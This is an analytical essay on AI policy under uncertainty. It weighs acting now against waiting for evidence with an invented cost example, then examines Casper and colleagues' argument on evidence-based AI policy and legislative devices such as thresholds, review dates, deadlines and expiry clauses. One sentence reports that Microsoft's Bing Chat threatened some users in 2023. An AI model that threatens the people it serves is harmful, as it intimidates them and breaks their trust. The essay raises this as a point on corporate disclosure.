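In this invented example, a regulator is considering a safety rule for a new AI product. The rule would cost companies $50 million and would stop all harm from the day it applied. There is a 40 percent chance that the product is harmful, in which case it does $2 million of damage a month. In a year, a study will settle whether the product is harmful.

Acting now costs 50, whatever the study would have found. Waiting costs nothing if the product turns out to be harmless. If it is harmful, the public bears a year of damage and companies then pay for the rule, so the expected cost of waiting is

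0.4 × (24 + 50) = 29.6

Waiting is cheaper by 20.4, because six times out of ten it avoids an unnecessary rule. The result depends on damage staying at 2 a month. If damage starts at 2 and grows by 25 percent a month as more people use the product, the year's total is

2 × (1.25^12 − 1) ÷ 0.25 ≈ 108

and waiting costs 0.4 × (108 + 50) ≈ 63, so acting now is better. The answer changes when growth reaches about 19 percent a month, which means that damage doubles every four months. An analyst who has time to check only one assumption should check this one.

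Other assumptions can reverse the result even if damage stays steady. In two rows of the table, a harmful product without a rule would cause further damage of 200 in later years.

| Change to the example | Cost of waiting | Cost of acting now |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 | 50 |
| Damage grows by 25 percent a month | About 63 | 50 |
| Lawmakers have only a 60 percent chance of passing the rule after the study | 53.6 | 50 |
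| The later rule exempts products on sale, which cause a third of the further damage | 56.3 | 50 |
| Nobody does the study, and the regulator adopts the rule a year later anyway | 59.6 | 50 |

The third row matters most in the United States. In this example, waiting is worthwhile only if lawmakers have at least a 66 percent chance of passing the rule once the study is finished, and few bills in Congress have odds that good.

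The example also assumes that the early rule works and that its cost is lost for good. A badly designed rule would make acting now look worse. A rule that is cheap to withdraw would make it look better. If companies could recover half their costs when the study cleared the product, acting now would cost

0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 25 = 35

This is still more than 29.6, but the gap has shrunk from 20.4 to 5.4, which is why Collingridge's advice to prefer correctable choices is useful.

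### Is a demand for evidence a way of delaying?

The last row of the table describes a common situation in AI policy, in which officials wait for evidence that nobody is required to produce. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a high standard of proof for regulation can make the proof harder to get. Governor Gavin Newsom appealed to science and evidence when he vetoed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in 2024. The investor Martin Casado wanted lawmakers to wait until they understood how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that highly committal rules should require evidence of risk that meets a high standard.

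Casper and colleagues answer by comparing the AI debate with earlier ones over tobacco and climate change. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990, the physicist Fred Singer called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic action. They print these passages beside a 2024 letter to Newsom from members of Congress, with the subjects blacked out, and it is hard to tell which is about AI. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who helped the company delay regulation and later broke with it: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

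They also argue that companies hold much of the evidence and have reasons not to share it. Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023. Lawyers advise firms not to put dangers in writing, because a plaintiff may later show the documents to a jury.

From this, Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI systems, and the researchers accept that poor understanding can be a good reason to postpone such rules. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by making them keep records, and the researchers see poor understanding as a reason to adopt these. They list 15 process goals meant to produce evidence, including a government AI institute, registration of frontier models, internal and independent risk assessments, incident reports, and whistleblower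 protection. By their count, in February 2025 the EU met nine of the goals in full and five in part, while the United States and Britain each met one, by having an institute. No government met the goal of letting courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its peers.

The best reply to Casper and colleagues begins with their precedents. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the tobacco companies were disputing evidence that existed. Their conduct shows that people can abuse a demand for evidence, but not that the demand is wrong where evidence is thin. Casper and colleagues also picked cases in which the alarm proved right, so their list doesn't show how often alarms are justified. The alarm over the sweetener saccharin did not hold up. The US Food and Drug Administration proposed a ban in 1977 after experiments on rats, and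 Congress required a warning label instead. Researchers later found that the way saccharin caused tumours in rats did not apply to people, and Congress dropped the label in 2000.

Process rules are not neutral either. A duty to register models above a compute threshold draws officials' attention to large training runs and away from efficient models that may be just as capable. Casper and colleagues also intend the documents to expose companies to liability, which gives developers a reason to write them as blandly as the rules allow. They answer the worry that reporting leads to stricter rules by saying that officials would then be acting on evidence. This is a fair answer only if the reports show low risks as readily as high ones.

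The two sides are closer than the tobacco comparison suggests. Bommasani and his co-authors reserved their high standard for highly committal rules, and both sides called for a registry and incident reporting, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. The two sides differ over who should be made to carry out these measures, since Bommasani's article gave regulators no particular role. Five of its seventeen authors had ties to AI companies that the article did not list, which is a reason to check its reasoning but doesn't refute it. Newsom's record fits the distinction between process and substance. A year after vetoing SB 1047, he signed California's frontier safety law, which mostly requires developers to publish and report information.

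The numerical example shows what a process rule is worth. Suppose a reporting duty costs 5 and makes the study possible. Waiting then costs 34.6 in total, compared with 59.6 for waiting without a study and 50 for acting now. The duty would be worth having if it cost less than 20.4. Each of the 15 goals should pass the same test of whether the information could change a decision. Incident reports pass easily. Labels on AI-generated content mainly help readers and investigators, so they need a separate justification.

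### Choosing what silence leads to

Where lawmakers do write a rule, they can also decide what happens if nobody looks at it again.

| Device | What happens if nobody acts | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Indexing | A figure moves by formula | A compute threshold tied to the largest known training run (hypothetical) |
| Delegated power to amend | The figure stays, but one body can change it without a new law | The Commission's power over the AI Act's compute threshold |
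| Review date | The rule stays, but an official has to report on it | California's yearly advice on its definitions |
| Agency deadline | The agency breaks the law, and somebody may sue | Three 180-day deadlines in the FRONTIER Act |
| Harsh fallback | An outcome that the parties dislike takes effect | The AI Act's high-risk duties, due in August 2026 without standards |
| Expiry date | The rule ends | The three-year limit on preemption in the June 2026 House draft |

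**Indexing** needs no further decision. Ohio voters tied the state's minimum wage to consumer prices in 2006. In July 2009 it was $7.30 an hour, and the federal minimum was $7.25. In 2026 the federal minimum is still $7.25, while Ohio's has risen to $11.00 without legislators having to vote for any of the increases.

A wrong formula does damage just as automatically. In 1972 Congress indexed Social Security pensions in a way that counted inflation twice for future retirees, and it had to correct the formula in 1977. A compute threshold would be harder to index than a wage, because people disagree about its purpose. If the EU's line of 10^25 FLOP is meant to follow the frontier, it should have grown fivefold a year with the largest training runs since December 2023:

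10^25 × 5 × 5 × 5 ≈ 1.3 × 10^27

If it is meant to catch every model as able as those of 2023, it should have fallen threefold a year as training became more efficient:

10^25 ÷ (3 × 3 × 3) ≈ 3.7 × 10^23

After three years the results differ by a factor of more than 3,000. Lawmakers who can't agree on the threshold's purpose therefore can't index it, and may prefer to let an official adjust it.

The AI Act uses **delegated power**. The Commission must change the threshold by delegated act when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. A delegated act takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, which either can extend by three more. A change therefore passes if neither body acts, whereas an ordinary law needs both to vote for it. The power lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically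 unless either body opposes the renewal.

American drug law shows how fast such a power can work. Makers of synthetic drugs used to escape a ban by altering a molecule slightly. Since 1984 the federal government has been able to ban a new substance temporarily without going back to Congress, and in February 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration used this power to ban a whole family of fentanyl variants with a single order. This is evidence that the law kept up with new variants, but not that the ban saved lives, since overdose deaths kept rising for several years.

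Delegated power fails when its holder doesn't use it. The Commission has had the power to change the figure since 2024, and it is still 10^25. Kolt and colleagues observe that such governance frameworks don't specify what information should lead to a change. They think this flexibility may be better than a detailed list, since nobody can foresee every development. But it also means that outsiders can't point to a missed trigger and demand action.

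A law may also let a regulator change a threshold in only one direction. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the bill's threshold of 10^26 FLOP but not lower it. The official would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, even though these are the main reason to lower the threshold. If training runs below the threshold begin to produce dangerous models, only another act of Congress could bring them under the law. The restriction does protect small developers from a regulator who wants to expand the law's reach. As a compromise, Congress could let the official lower the threshold, subject to a congressional veto within a fixed period, much as in the EU.

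**Review dates** require someone to look at a rule, but not to change it. Starting by January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year on whether to update the definitions in the state's frontier safety law. The June 2026 House draft contained a similar duty for a federal AI centre from 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Both the California legislature and Congress could ignore the advice.

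The effect of a review duty depends on whether anyone enforces it. In 1977 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to review its air quality standards every five years, but the 1978 limit for lead stayed the same for thirty years. The agency made it ten times stricter in 2008, after campaigners sued over the overdue review and won a court order. The duty gave the campaigners grounds to sue, but a generation of children had grown up under the old limit by the time it changed. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to decide at least every two years whether the threshold should rise, and to publish the reasons. Published reasons are easier to challenge than silence, but both the review and the power to change the threshold cover only increases.

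**Agency deadlines** set dates for the work that follows a statute. The FRONTIER Act sets 180-day deadlines for rules on minimum standards for safety frameworks, the licensing of independent verifiers, and which changes to a model count as substantial. That looks optimistic, because the post responsible does not exist yet and the bill requires public notice and comment on every rule. Congress sets no such limit for itself. The House sent the bill to two committees on July 23 and let the Speaker decide how long the second would have, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

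A deadline is weak on its own. In 1976 Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency 18 months to write rules on hazardous waste, and the main rules came out in 1980, about two years late and after lawsuits. Deadlines work better when they come with funding. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug makers for reviews in return for target dates, and the median time to approve a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. The fees paid for more reviewers, so the target dates weren't the only cause of the drop. The dates may also have encouraged haste. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved shortly before a deadline had more safety problems later than other drugs, though the agency's analysts disputed the data.

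**Harsh fallback rules** go further by making delay unpleasant for those who would otherwise benefit from it. The best evidence also comes from hazardous waste, because Congress tried a mild and a severe version on the same agency. In 1984 it ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for listed wastes in three batches. Missing the deadlines for the first two batches brought only limited restrictions, and the agency left many wastes without standards. But any waste that still lacked a standard in May 1990 would be banned from landfills. The agency finished the remaining standards by then, although it gave companies extra time to comply for some wastes. The threat of a ban made chemical companies, which might otherwise have welcomed delay, want the agency to finish.

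Such a threat can fail if the people it targets let it happen or if lawmakers remove it before it takes effect. In 2011 Congress scheduled automatic spending cuts that both parties disliked, to make a special committee agree on a better budget. The committee failed, and the cuts began in March 2013. The EU removed the threat posed by its August 2026 deadline before it took effect. A fallback is more credible if it hurts the people who can prevent it more than it hurts bystanders.

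The FRONTIER Act would only partly guard against agency delay. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework within a year of enactment, even if the agency missed its deadline for setting minimum standards. The largest developers would also need a licensed verifier to assess them, but no one could get a licence until the agency had written the licensing rules, so those developers would escape assessment until then. Lawmakers could close this gap by delaying federal preemption of state laws until the federal rules are in force. Companies that want a single national standard would then have a reason to press the agency to finish.

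### When an expiry date becomes a veto

An expiry date ends a rule unless lawmakers renew it, so its supporters have to defend it again. This works well when every party needs the rule. The law that lets the FDA charge drug makers fees expires every five years, and Congress has renewed it all six times. Drug makers want quick reviews, the agency would lose staff without the money, and lawmakers have used several renewals to change other parts of drug law.

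An expiry date can also limit a power that officials might abuse. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026), a provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, and renewal would need a new finding. This prevents an emergency order from becoming permanent through neglect, but if the danger lasts and officials miss the renewal deadline, the developer may use the model again.

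The same feature helps anyone who wants a rule to end. The invented bill with six stages and a 70 percent chance at each passes about 12 percent of the time. A permanent rule therefore survives about 88 percent of the time if its opponents need such a bill to repeal it, while an expiring rule survives about 12 percent of the time if its supporters need one to renew it. Opinion about the rule could be identical in both cases. Even with a 90 percent chance at each stage, a renewal would pass only 53 percent of the time.

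In 1994 Congress banned certain semi-automatic rifles for ten years. The House voted to repeal the ban in 1996, but the Senate never took up the repeal, so the ban stayed in force. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to attach a renewal to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits. The bill's own supporters then turned against it, and it failed. House leaders did not schedule a vote on renewal, and the ban lapsed that September. By Bachrach and Baratz's definition the lapse was a nondecision, and the ten-year limit had made it possible.

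Renewals can fail even when a law has broad support. The Cybersecurity Act of 2015 protects companies that share information about cyber threats. Its main provisions lapsed on October 1, 2025, after Senator Rand Paul, who chaired the responsible committee, opposed a simple renewal. Congress revived them temporarily that November. The June 2026 House draft that proposed a three-year limit on preemption would also have extended the act to 2035, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.

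In that draft, the time limit applied to preemption, and the summary lists none for the developers' duties. Companies would therefore keep their federal obligations when the states regained their power to regulate. For people who distrust preemption, this is better than having the duties expire too.

They should not rely entirely on the three-year limit, because Congress can keep renewing a temporary ban. In 1998 it barred states from taxing internet access for three years, then extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016. Each extension was easier to defend than a new ban would have been, because customers were used to untaxed access and most states had no revenue from it to lose. After three years without state frontier laws, companies would have organised their compliance around federal rules, and the state offices that might have enforced the laws could be small or gone.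 The July bill offers even less protection, since the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan mentions no end date for the bill's preemption clause, although the clause covers a narrower set of state laws.

States could make a permanent extension less likely by keeping their laws on the books during the three years and paying a small staff to follow the federal reports. Congress could also require an independent report on what the ban had achieved, due some months before it ended, so that members would vote on renewal from evidence as well as habit. A drafter who adds an expiry date should also name the people who could block a renewal and those who would find it easy to extend. If either group is the one the rule was meant to restrain, the expiry date should go on a different clause.
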